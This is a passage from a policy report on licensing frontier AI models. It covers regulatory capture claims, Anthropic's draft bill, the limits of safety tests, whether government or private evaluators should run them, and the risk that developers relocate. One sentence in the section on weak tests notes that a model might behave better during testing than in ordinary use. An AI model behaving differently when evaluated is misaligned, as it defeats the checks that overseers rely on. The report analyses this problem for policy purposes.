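David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. Critics made the same charge in 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate to create a licensing agency.

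The economic argument is sound, because much of what a review involves costs about the same whatever the company's size. If one review cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion a year and 10% for one that brings in $50 million. Large companies also have the lawyers and former officials to influence how the regulator writes its rules. ARI's August paper noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

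Some evidence suggests a different kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies. Hashim (2026) replied in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

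Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking both rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak. Both accusations could be partly right, because a company might welcome costly paperwork that burdens its rivals while resisting any power to stop its own products. Amodei's November plan fits this pattern less well. A power to block training would be a serious risk to Anthropic, and a waiting period before internal use hurts the company with the strongest model most, because its rivals can use the time to catch up.

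Support from groups with no AI company to protect also counts against Sacks's explanation. The September letter to the Senate that ARI published came from 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits because they did not trust companies to write their own rules.

A bill can limit capture by exempting developers below a revenue threshold (as SB 53 does for most of its duties), charging fees in proportion to revenue, publishing the tests' general requirements, and barring officials from joining a developer soon after reviewing its models. These measures do not address the broader worry that a licensing agency may later extend its authority to smaller developers. Legislators could prevent that by writing the thresholds into the statute, but at the current pace of progress, fixed thresholds soon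 go out of date.

### Weak tests and who should run them

A licence based on poor tests could be worse than no licence, because customers may take approval as proof of safety. Carpenter and Ezell's point about unknown harms applies to these tests, since an evaluator can check whether a model will help someone make a known pathogen but cannot check for a danger nobody has thought of. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

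Requiring approval for AI models can improve the tests used to evaluate them. Drug companies ran few rigorous trials before 1962, when American law began requiring them to prove that their drugs worked. They then had to pay for good evidence, and over time regulators and scientists developed better standards for it. A licensing rule for AI might create similar demand for good tests. But the tests would still be poor for early applicants, and a regulator that relied on them too heavily could confidently approve a dangerous model.

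The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent organisations for this work, while the SAFE bill gives it to the government. ARI argues that the government must do it first, because an independent market for these checks does not exist yet and will take time to develop. Approved private evaluators could then gradually take over, with the government keeping the authority to act if they fail.

This is a reasonable sequence, though neither kind of evaluator is fully independent. Private evaluators depend on a few developers for their income, and government evaluators work for an administration that may want a model released or blocked for political reasons. Publishing the evaluators' methods and general findings would help with both problems.

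### Developers moving abroad

A strict rule might push development to another country. Uber moved its test cars from California to Arizona within days of losing their registrations, and software is easier to move than cars. But a frontier developer also needs large data centres and specialised staff, which take much longer to move.

The risk that developers will move abroad depends on what the rule covers. A release licence would apply to anyone who wants to sell in the United States, so a company would gain little by moving its headquarters. A limit on training or internal use is easier to avoid, because a developer could do that work elsewhere. The EU, Korea and China all allow training without permission, so an American training licence would be stricter than their rules. Congress could extend the requirement to the foreign operations of American companies, but it would still not cover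 a foreign developer with no American business.

Foreign competitors could also catch up even if nobody moved abroad. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the strongest American ones, so a 90-day wait could erase much of that lead if it stopped all progress. The AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that the actual loss from a short delay would be much smaller. China's filing rule is little help in judging this because it applies only to public services. No country has yet tried a compulsory wait before internal use.
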